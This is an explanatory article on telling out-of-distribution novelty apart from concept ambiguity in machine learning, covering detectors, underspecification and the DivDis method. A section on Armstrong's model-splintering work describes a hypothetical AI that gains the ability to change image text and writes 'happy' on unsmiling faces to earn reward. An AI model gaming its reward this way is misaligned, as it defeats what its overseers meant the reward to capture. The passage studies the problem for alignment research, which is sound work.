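# Concept ambiguity and novelty: telling disagreement among hypotheses from unfamiliar inputs

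## Two reasons a learner may not know the answer

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, usually because nobody can write the rule down directly. To sort photographs of animals, a programmer collects photographs, labels each with the right answer, and runs a program that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. The photographs are the training inputs. A hypothesis is any candidate rule that takes an input and returns an answer, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the program can consider. For a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition today, the class contains every rule the network can express under some setting of its adjustable numbers.

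The error of a hypothesis is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the label. A hypothesis that mislabels 30 out of 1,000 photographs has an error of 3 percent on them. Training lowers the error, or a smoother stand-in for it called the loss. In deployment, the hypothesis is applied to new inputs that nobody has labelled. A low training error is a reason to trust it there only if the new inputs resemble the training inputs. Most learning algorithms assume that both come from the same probability distribution. An input from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution.

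Input density, written p(x), measures how much an input x resembles the training data. If the training photographs were points on a map, with similar photographs close together, p(x) would measure how crowded the map is around x. A low density does not prove that the distribution has changed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may be a rare draw from the training distribution itself.

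Whether a photograph is familiar also depends on how it is represented. The representation might be the raw pixels, a short list of named features such as "animal" and "background", or the activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. An input can be close to many training examples in one representation and far from all of them in another. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs and measured how far the dogs' activations lay from those of the training pictures. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with those of cats, because the network had never needed to tell the two apart. The distance score separated dogs from the training classes at 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

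### A thousand photographs

Suppose the training set holds 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 photographs of camels, all on sand. One hypothesis uses only the animal to classify each photograph, and another uses only the ground. Both give the right answer on all 1,000 photographs, so the learner can't use training error to choose between them.

They are not the only two. If a photograph has just two features, the animal and the background, then four kinds of photograph are possible and the training set contains two of them. A rule has to return something on the other two kinds as well, and the data place no constraint on what. That leaves four rules with zero error:

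| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Reads the background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" if the animal is a cow or the ground is grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |
| "Cow" only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |

Another thousand cows on grass would not eliminate any of the four hypotheses. One labelled cow on sand would eliminate two, and a labelled camel on grass would then leave only one.

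Now suppose the input is a chest X-ray. It shows no animal or ground, nothing in the training set resembles it, and "cow or camel?" has no right answer. All four rules may still return "cow" or "camel", since they have no other outputs. They may even agree, for instance if each returns "camel" whenever it finds neither a cow nor grass.

The X-ray has high novelty, meaning that it is unusual relative to the training inputs, whether measured by density, distance or a ratio of likelihoods. Novelty doesn't depend on labels, so one could compute it for photographs that nobody had sorted into cows and camels. The cow on sand is a case of concept ambiguity, in which hypotheses that fit the labelled training data equally well give different answers on an input. Concept ambiguity depends on the labels and the hypothesis class, because these determine which hypotheses remain candidates (the near-optimal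 set, in the formal treatment). A related term is underspecification, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad) uses for the existence of several models that have indistinguishable accuracy on the original kind of data but differ in other respects, such as performance on other data. Underspecification is a property of a whole learning problem, whereas concept ambiguity is a property of a particular input. For example, the problem above is underspecified, but a cow on grass is not ambiguous.

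### Where the tidy example departs from the literature

The cows and camels are a stock example in machine learning, though the match between animal and background is usually imperfect. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents them as a thought experiment in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these pictures fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

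If most of the cows stand on grass, but not all, the data can separate the two rules. Suppose that 400 of the 500 cows stand on grass and the other 100 on sand. The background rule now mislabels 100 of the 1,000 photographs, or 10 percent, while the animal rule still mislabels none. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes a strict form of this argument, in which grass cannot be what "cow" means if it goes with cows in only 80 percent of the data. The paper also notes that under so strict a standard, a few pictures wrongly labeled "cow" would be grounds for discarding the features of real cows too.

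Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a milder version, with one set of pictures in which 80 percent of the cows are on pasture and a second set, from another country, in which 90 percent are. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both sets but differs between them, and they treat that variation as the sign that a learner should discard the link.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) argues that a network may rely on the background, even when some training pictures contradict it, because background colour is very easy to use and using it barely hurts the loss. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds both conditions into an artificial data set. The background matches the animal in 95, 97 or 99 percent of cases, depending on the environment, so a rule based on the background alone is wrong in only 5, 3 or 1 percent. The background signal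 is also a hundred times larger in scale than the animal signal.

In all of these versions, the training data contain evidence against the background rule, but the learner gives it too little weight. A better method could in principle do better with the same pictures. Photographs of 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand contain no such evidence, so no method can choose between the rules without another label or an assumption about which rules are more likely. The perfect split is therefore the better example for this question, even though real data seldom split perfectly.

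### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The question also comes from work on how to give an AI system a goal that still makes sense when circumstances change. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this problem, which he called model splintering, in the opening post of *Generalised models*, a short sequence on the AI Alignment Forum. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he explained that a model splinters when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is the work of extending the old concept past the point where it broke down.

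The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart. This definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors redefined death in terms of the brain, and they will have to redefine it again if technology can someday rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues conclude from such cases that nearly all human concepts outside mathematics are labels for bundles of correlated features. A concept splinters when its features stop occurring together.

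In the terms used above, the correlated features are the cow and the grass, and the break is the cow on sand. Armstrong's example in the interview has the same structure. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system earns reward, the score that it learns to maximize, for images labelled as happy. Later it gains the ability to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. The old reward can now be extended in at least two ways, one based on the face and one based on the word. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the face and the word no longer match and to generate several candidates for what its reward might have meant.

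He also gives an example of how a learner might notice such a split. The learner sorts images that show either a handwritten zero above another zero or a handwritten one above another one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit is also a feature that would be enough to sort the images, so there are hundreds of possible extrapolations. Which of them matter depends on the images the learner sees next. If many show a zero above a one, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits. If half of a digit has changed, a different split is useful. These later images don't need labels to show which split is useful. Similarly, an unlabeled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to show that animal and ground can separate, but a label is needed to tell which of the two "cow" was meant to refer to.

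There may be no single correct way to repair the concept. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led to two concepts, one in physics and one in the study of how heat feels. Armstrong describes a continuum from a car in a new colour, where extrapolation is trivial, to a change in one's basic picture of the world, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

### Splintering as a detector, and an objection

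Armstrong's opening post treats splintering as a way to detect that a system has left its training distribution. The post describes a model as a set of features, the environments in which the model holds, and a probability distribution that ties the features together. In its example, a system sorts smooth red cubes that contain palladium from furry blue eggs that contain vanadium. The system is unaware of the metals at first, but later learns to detect them. Metal and shape always match in training, but many of the cubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The reward for sorting the objects correctly can then be restated in several natural ways using the richer set of features, and these restatements disagree. Armstrong proposes looking for such disagreement, starting from the training environment, as a sign of being out of distribution, even on features that neither the human nor the system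 noticed during training. He adds that when a reward splinters, it is a good time to ask a human for feedback and act more cautiously.

The word "natural" matters here because a rule such as "red things, except this particular one" also fits the training data. If every fitting rule counted, any new object would splinter the reward. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a version of this worry. The Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new record length nearly every day, and for any concept one can invent a reading that flips once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong accepted that splintering in this loose sense happens all the time, but he would ignore the flipped readings unless there is some evidence of a flip. That seems reasonable, but it is a decision about the hypothesis class, and the amount of ambiguity a learner finds will depend on it.

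A commenter on the post thought splintering was only weakly linked to out-of-distribution behaviour. The commenter gave the example of a classifier that trains only on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so learns to sort by colour. If it is then shown white cats and black dogs, it has moved out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are unchanged, so the model has not been refined. The commenter therefore suggested that moving out of distribution happens to a classifier, while splintering is something a learning system does to itself, or else that splintering can have either cause. When Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, the commenter replied that it affects prevention. One could prevent the first problem by improving the environment or having the system detect that it is moving out of distribution, and the second by changing the learning system. The commenter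 agreed that the remedies might be much the same once the problem has occurred.

The commenter is right that an input can be out of distribution even when the model doesn't change. But the example doesn't separate novelty from concept ambiguity. A white cat is an unusual picture for this classifier, and "sort by colour" and "sort by species" also give different answers for it. Separating the two signals requires inputs that have one property but not the other.

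### The wrong question, or none

A learner that watches only for novelty asks its supervisor about any input that is unusual enough. It asks about a cow on grass with a hot-air balloon behind it. All four rules in the table agree that this is a cow, so the answer takes some of the supervisor's time and eliminates none of them. The learner may not ask about a cow on sand, because it has seen 500 cows and 500 stretches of sand. Whether it asks depends on the representation, and in particular on whether the novelty measure responds to the pairing or only to the parts. If it doesn't ask and happens to have settled on the background rule, it labels the cow a camel.

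A learner that looks only for disagreement among its rules has the opposite problem. It will ask about the cow on sand, which is the useful question, but it may pass over the X-ray because its surviving rules happen to give the same answer. Li and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that has some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. They argue that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution, and that methods that use the first to measure the second can both miss unfamiliar inputs and flag familiar ones.

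Disagreement also requires more than one hypothesis. An ordinary training run produces a single rule and keeps no record of the others that would have fitted the data as well. If a network that relies on the background calls the cow a camel, it has no second rule that could give a different answer.

Even when a learner correctly stops to ask about an input, ambiguity and novelty call for different questions. For the cow on sand, the learner needs to know which feature the label follows, and "cow or camel?" is a good way to ask. If it asks the same question about the X-ray, the supervisor has to pick one of two false answers. Training on that answer gives the learner a false label in a region where it has no other data to correct it. For the X-ray, the learner would do better to ask whether the picture belongs to the task at all.

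## Novelty: how unusual an input is

A program needs a score that is high for the chest X-ray and low for another cow on grass, so that it flags only the X-ray. Researchers mostly use one of four scores: how low the density of training inputs is around the new input, its distance to the nearest training input, its Mahalanobis distance from the training data in a neural network's feature space, or the ratio of its likelihood under some other distribution to its likelihood under the training distribution.

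### Density and distance

A density detector flags every input whose density p(x) falls below a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to set the threshold from a tolerable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5 percent, the detector accepts the smallest region of high density that holds at least 95 percent of the training distribution and flags everything outside it.

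Estimating a density for photographs is difficult, so many detectors measure distance instead. The simplest score is the distance from the new input to the nearest training input, or to the tenth nearest, which a single stray photograph affects less. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) notes that this score avoids the assumption that the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in one or more dimensions). The score is still closely related to density. If the k-th nearest of n training points lies at distance r in a space of d dimensions, a standard estimate of the density is k/(n·V·r^d), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a fixed k, ranking inputs from nearest to farthest is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density.

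Euclidean distance weights all features equally, even when some vary much more than others. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 units in the training data and another has a standard deviation of 1. An input 10 units from the average in the first feature is ordinary, but an input 10 units from the average in the second is very unusual. Mahalanobis distance measures both in standard deviations, so the first input is at distance 1 and the second at distance 10. It also accounts for correlations between features.

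In a neural network, the features are usually the activations of the last layer before the output, written e(x). The detector computes the average activations μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations spread around those averages. The squared distance of a new input is then

d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

If each class had a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the log density of the nearest class would be a constant minus d²/2, so a larger d would mean a lower density.

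### The likelihood ratio

Density and distance compare an input with the training data alone. The likelihood ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x), also uses the distribution that the unusual inputs come from. Suppose that a second camera starts to send photographs to the cow and camel classifier, and that it runs mostly at night:

| Photograph | Share of training data | Share from the new camera | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
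| Day | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Fog | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Night | 5% | 85% | 17 |

A detector allowed to raise false alarms on 5 percent of the training distribution can flag either fog or night. Flagging night catches 85 percent of the new camera's photographs, and flagging fog catches 5 percent. Fog and night have the same density in the training data, but the ratio of the new camera's density to the training density is higher for night, so the detector should use the ratio to choose between them.

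The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) generalizes this example. Flagging an input raises the false-alarm rate by the input's probability under the training distribution and raises the detection rate by its probability under the alternative. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a detector catches the most OOD inputs by flagging those with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the lemma to OOD detection and conclude that a threshold on the ratio is optimal however one weighs the two kinds of error. The ratio therefore also has the highest AUROC of any score. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random input from the training distribution, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

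The lemma requires a known alternative. If the new camera ran mostly in fog, with shares of 10, 85 and 5 percent, the best detector would flag fog and ignore night, so no detector with the same allowance is best against both cameras. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), about the search for unknown physics in particle data, makes the same point about open-ended alternatives. Its method compares the density of the observed data with the density expected from known processes. In the limit, this is the best way to show that the data contain something else, but probably not the best way to find any particular new signal. Someone with a batch of unlabelled photographs from the new camera could likewise estimate their density and divide it by the training density, but this isn't possible for someone who has to judge a single photograph on arrival.

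A detector with no explicit model of anomalies still makes an assumption about how they are distributed. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) states that if anomalies are spread uniformly over the input space, flagging the regions of lowest density is the most powerful test. This is because the anomaly density in the numerator of the likelihood ratio is then constant, so the ratio is highest where p(x) is lowest. For photographs, a uniform draw over all pixel values looks like static. Few of the unfamiliar pictures a classifier receives look like that, so a detector that is optimal for static may be poor at flagging photographs of dogs when dogs are unfamiliar.

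As Paplhám and colleagues point out, the likelihood ratio depends only on how inputs are distributed, so neither the labels nor the task's loss affects it. The same holds for density. If the supervisor replaced "cow or camel?" with "day or night?", every photograph would keep the same density and ratio, but different photographs would become hard to classify. Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features is a partial exception, because labels shape the features and determine the class averages. Even so, the distance doesn't measure whether rival hypotheses agree on the input or how serious a mistake would be.

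### The densest point is almost never sampled

An input can be atypical without having a low density. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is highest at the centre, where all 1,000 numbers are zero. But a sample's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of 1,000 squares, each of which is 1 on average, so it is nearly always close to √1000, or about 31.6. Fewer than one sample in 10^138 comes within half that distance. The density at a typical sample is about 10^217 times lower than at the centre, but there is so much more space far from the centre that almost every sample lands there.

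A density detector would therefore rate the all-zero point as the most normal input, even though nobody would ever sample it. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) contrasts such detectors with ones that accept an input only if its log-density falls within a narrow interval. The latter also flag inputs whose density is too high.

Li and colleagues use the same Gaussian to show that typicality also has a weakness, because it depends on how a point is summarised. The all-zero point is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its 1,000 coordinates, which is close to 0 for ordinary samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has an ordinary distance, 31.6, but a very unusual average. Someone has to choose which summary to use, since the data don't determine which one matters.

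How novel an input looks also depends on the level of detail in the model. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how often each breed occurs will typically give any dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat, so every dog looks more novel than every cat. To detect other animals, it would be better to model only the two categories, "dog" and "cat".

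### Which features to measure

The network classified 95 percent of its own test pictures correctly, but its Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from its training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. High accuracy on the training classes therefore doesn't guarantee features that can separate a new class from them.

A second problem is that irrelevant features can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on three outside collections: photographs of other ImageNet classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and pictures from the nature site iNaturalist. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both the ImageNet pictures and the outside pictures, and called it an oracle because no deployed detector would have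 the outside pictures in advance. Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, and they traced much of the gap to irrelevant features. To show this, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the two sets of pictures together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points out of 100 on average.

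Ten points is a best case, since the outside pictures were used to choose both the directions and how many to keep. The directions also failed to transfer in one of the networks, where those that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist pictures harder to detect. The Neyman–Pearson argument predicts this, because picking the right directions uses knowledge about the alternative.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of that knowledge carries over from one alternative to another. They fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and of six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. In one arm, the detector trained on half of an outside collection and faced the other half. In the other, it trained on several outside collections and faced one it had never seen. For comparison, they used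 a score with no fitted constants that builds on Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the average AUROC on a scale of 100:

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing fitted to outside pictures | 89.13 | 80.84 |
| Fitted to the same outside collection | 98.91 | 94.51 |
| Fitted to other outside collections | 91.65 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared when the detector was tested on a collection it had not been fitted on. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the score that used no outside pictures. The loss shrank as Lee and Kang added collections to the training mix and was still shrinking at the largest mix they could assemble, so a broad sample of outside pictures may help. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection was also safe.

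### Confident mistakes

Many OOD detectors flag an input when the classifier's confidence is low, rather than measuring the input's position. They may, for example, use the probability the classifier gives to its top class. Confidence takes little compute, but it can be high on a strange input, as with the airplane that a cat-and-dog classifier mislabels.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified them as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. A much larger network trained on ImageNet was equally confident about pictures of striped textures, and detectors based on confidence did no better than chance at detecting them.

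Across 14 networks and three outside collections, a detector using the top-class probability accepted an average of 66.5 percent of outside pictures when its threshold was set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ones. Random guessing would accept 95 percent of both. In a language task, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the model was 96.3 percent accurate on its own kind of data. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, its confidence scores accepted about 95 percent, the same as guessing. The language result is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it appears, because the captions pose the same task with the same labels, and some confidence is justified if the model still answers correctly.

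Low confidence can also arise on ordinary inputs. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that confidence was lower on these photographs than on other ImageNet photographs, and that confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### A worse density model can be a better detector

If classifiers are the wrong tool, the obvious alternative is a generative model, which learns the input distribution p(x) directly. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of why this can disappoint. The training data come from N(0,1) and the OOD data from N(2,1). The model is a normal distribution N(μ,1) whose mean μ can take any value, and an input counts as novel when its density under the model is low.

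The correct model has μ = 0. It flags inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.855. But all of the flags on the left are misplaced. At x = −2.5, the density is low, yet the input is about 1,100 times likelier to come from the training data than from the OOD data. Moving the centre to μ = −1 clearly misdescribes the training data but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As μ goes to minus infinity, the detector ranks inputs by x alone, with larger values counted as more novel. The AUROC then approaches 0.921, the best any detector can achieve, because the likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), also rises with x.

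The wrong model does better only because its error happens to help with this OOD distribution. If the OOD data came from N(−2,1) instead, the model with μ = −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the correct model would still have 0.855. The example shows that a better fit to the training data doesn't necessarily improve detection of a given OOD distribution, not that bad density models are better in general.

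The same happened with real networks. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian clouds to the features of an ImageNet network, which is the density model behind Mahalanobis distance. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, the model described the training data less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Among generative models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, those that gave the faces higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures of everyday objects and animals. A large image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist pictures. When Li and colleagues added noise to the texture pictures, the generator could often reconstruct them accurately despite never having trained on them, so its reconstruction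 error did not distinguish them from familiar inputs.

These results appear in the extended version. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argues only against supervised classifiers.

### Does pretraining solve the problem?

The standard explanation for these failures is that the networks were trained on too little data. Pretraining on many kinds of pictures can teach a network to distinguish dogs from cats, even if its final task involves neither. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally helps. In their tests of 54 networks, detection improved almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75 percent, beyond which results scattered. Some of the best networks had a hidden advantage, because their pretraining data included the collection that ImageNet-OOD was drawn from.

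The largest network in their scaling test was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with this network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector's was lower still. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle was a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might extract more from the same features. The gap between the ordinary detectors and the oracle is better supported, because a better oracle would only widen it.

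Later work has qualified the paper's argument more than refuted it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced one alarming result to a faulty benchmark. A detector for scanned documents had scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on memos that the benchmark labelled as OOD. But the network had trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the score rose to 0.911. Detectors still fell short of oracles after the correction, however. In 19 clean settings, an oracle classifier that used labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

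Further training doesn't reliably improve detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 networks and found that detection generally improves when a network reaches a baseline accuracy, but that using sophisticated training methods to push accuracy higher can make detection worse.

The hardest recent test of pretraining is *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). It uses 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Since these pictures were collected in the same way as the rest, a detector can't succeed by recognizing a different source. When set to accept 95 percent of ordinary pictures, the best of 21 detectors accepted 80.2 percent of the 655 with a ResNet-50, a modest network trained only on ImageNet. With DINOv3-7B, a pretrained network of 6.7 billion parameters, the best detector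 still accepted 64.4 percent. The 655 were selected from pictures that people had already mislabelled, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary unfamiliar inputs such as the chest X-ray. On other collections, the best detectors with a strong pretrained network accepted far fewer pictures, including 1.2 percent of one set of plant photographs.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match pictures to text. With these networks, a detector can compare a picture with the names of the 1,000 classes and with a second list of names for things outside them. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the class names, so the second list roughly describes the alternative. With the best of these networks and no second list, the best detector accepted 71.8 percent of the pictures. A second list of near relatives of each class, written by a language model, reduced this to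 51.3 percent, and a list of the true names of what the pictures showed reduced it to 6.0 percent.

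## Concept ambiguity: rival hypotheses that fit the data equally well

Density, distance and the likelihood ratio all compare a photograph with other photographs. But whether the label of a cow on sand is in doubt depends on which rules fit the training data, so a measure of concept ambiguity has to start from those rules.

### The near-optimal set

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define that set from a hypothesis class F, a training distribution p over inputs and labels, and a tolerance ε. The near-optimal set contains every rule in the class whose error on the training distribution is at most ε:

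F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }.

Here L_p(f) is the error of rule f or, more generally, its average loss. If F contains every rule based on the animal and the background, and ε is 0, the near-optimal set for the cows and camels is the four rules in the earlier table. If 100 of the 500 cows stand on sand, the background rule has an error of 10 percent, so it is in the set at ε = 15 percent but not at ε = 5 percent.

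The idea predates modern neural networks. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, then eliminates the rules that conflict with each new example. The rules that remain form the version space. This corresponds to a near-optimal set with ε = 0, except that error is measured on the examples rather than on the distribution they came from. Mitchell discussed the algorithm's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

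Because every surviving rule must fit the data perfectly, a single wrong label can eliminate the correct rule. A positive ε guards against this, but if the labels are so noisy that the best rule in the class has an error of 8 percent, a fixed threshold of ε = 5 percent leaves the set empty. Setting the threshold at ε above the lowest error any rule in the class achieves solves that problem.

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two near-optimal rules give different answers. A score for a single input x is the largest gap between any two of them:

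A(x) = max over f, g in F^ε of |f(x) − g(x)|,

where f(x) is the probability that f assigns to "cow", or simply 1 or 0 if the rule gives no probabilities. With the four rules, A(x) is 0 for a cow on grass and 1 for a cow on sand. Adding rules to the class or raising ε can only increase A(x), and one dissenting rule is enough to bring it to 1.

### Underspecification in practice

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues apply the same idea to a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many near-optimal rules. The pipeline doesn't distinguish between these rules, so arbitrary details of training determine which one it returns.

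Their simplest example is an epidemic in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but at the epidemic's peak about 48 percent of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second.

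D'Amour and colleagues show that the forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting program starts its search. Epidemiologists get around this by using outside information, such as patient measurements to estimate D and social contact data to estimate β.

The problem also occurs with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so modellers usually keep one from each cluster, and the 1,000 models differed in which variants they kept. The models were about equally accurate on the mostly British population used for training, but their accuracy varied far more on "non-British" participants. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so accuracy on the British group was a poor guide to which model to use elsewhere.

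Nobody can list the near-optimal set for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample it by retraining the same network with small changes, such as a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They regard the differences among these networks as a conservative indicator of the variation across the whole set, since retraining explores only part of it.

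Similar failures can have a different cause. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. A classifier that uses the marks can then be more accurate on the training distribution than any classifier that ignores them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the best rule for the training data uses the shortcut. If ε is small, every near-optimal rule may rely on the ink. These rules can then all make the same mistake on an unmarked lesion, and A(x) won't reveal the error.

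### Four quadrants

Lee and colleagues use a toy problem that makes the disagreement region easy to see. Each input is a point in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The labelled points of class 0 evenly fill the upper-left quadrant, and those of class 1 fill the lower-right. The unlabelled points cover all four quadrants.

Suppose the class contains only linear rules, which divide the square with a straight line. The two labelled quadrants meet at the centre, so a line that separates them perfectly must pass through the centre without entering either quadrant. This leaves the horizontal line, the vertical line and every line through the centre that rises to the right. The vertical line classifies points by x₁ alone, and the horizontal line by x₂ alone.

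Every line steeper than 45 degrees assigns the point (0.5, 0.5) to class 1, and every shallower line assigns it to class 0. The lines also disagree about every other point inside the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, so those two quadrants are the disagreement region, and A(x) is 1 throughout them.

That maximum does not show how the rules divide. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) have the same A(x), but if the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, the rules split evenly on the first point, while 93 percent of them assign the second to class 1. Labeling (0.5, 0.5) would eliminate half of the rules either way, whereas labeling (0.9, 0.1) would probably eliminate only 7 percent.

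### Training rivals on purpose

Ordinary training on this problem produces something close to the diagonal line and gives no hint of the others. Lee and colleagues' method, which they call DivDis, trains several rules at once. The rules share most of a neural network, but each has its own head, a final layer that turns the shared features into an answer. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

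1. The loss of each head on the labelled data, which keeps every head close to the near-optimal set.
2. The mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled data. This is zero when the answers are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no help in predicting the other.
3. An optional penalty on each head for giving the classes in unexpected proportions on the unlabelled data. Without it, a head could fit the labelled data and give the same answer to everything else.

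Lee and colleagues point out that if the heads were simply rewarded for disagreeing, one head could rely on the same features as another and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled input. Penalizing mutual information between the heads' answers rules this out, because one head's answers can be predicted from the other's just as well when the two are opposite as when they are identical.

Mutual information has a subtler advantage over a reward for disagreement, because it can distinguish pairs of rules that disagree equally often. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of the four combinations of animal and background. The animal rule and the background rule disagree on half of the photographs. A rule that predicts "cow" if either feature points to a cow and a rule that predicts "cow" only if both do also disagree on half. The mutual information is 0 for the first pair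 and about 0.12 bits for the second, so the method favours the first pair, in which each rule uses a single feature.

On the four-quadrant problem, two heads first learned similar lines, as they would in ordinary training. After about 100 steps the mutual information began to fall, and the heads separated, one relying on x₁ and the other on x₂. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads, their lines spanned the whole range of perfect fits, including the diagonal. In a three-dimensional version, independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates. Retraining with new random seeds can therefore miss most of the near-optimal solutions, even when the set of solutions is simple.

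Once the heads differ, a few labels can be enough to choose between them. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by the sum of |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| over all pairs of heads, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The sum is similar to A(x) but practical to compute. However, it covers only the heads that the method found, and it depends on how their predictions split.

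Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They removed every training picture in which the bird and background didn't match, which made the problem equivalent to the 1,000 cows and camels. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two DivDis heads with 16 extra labels reached 82.4 percent. Two independently trained networks with the same selection step reached only 36.0 percent, because neither relied on the bird.

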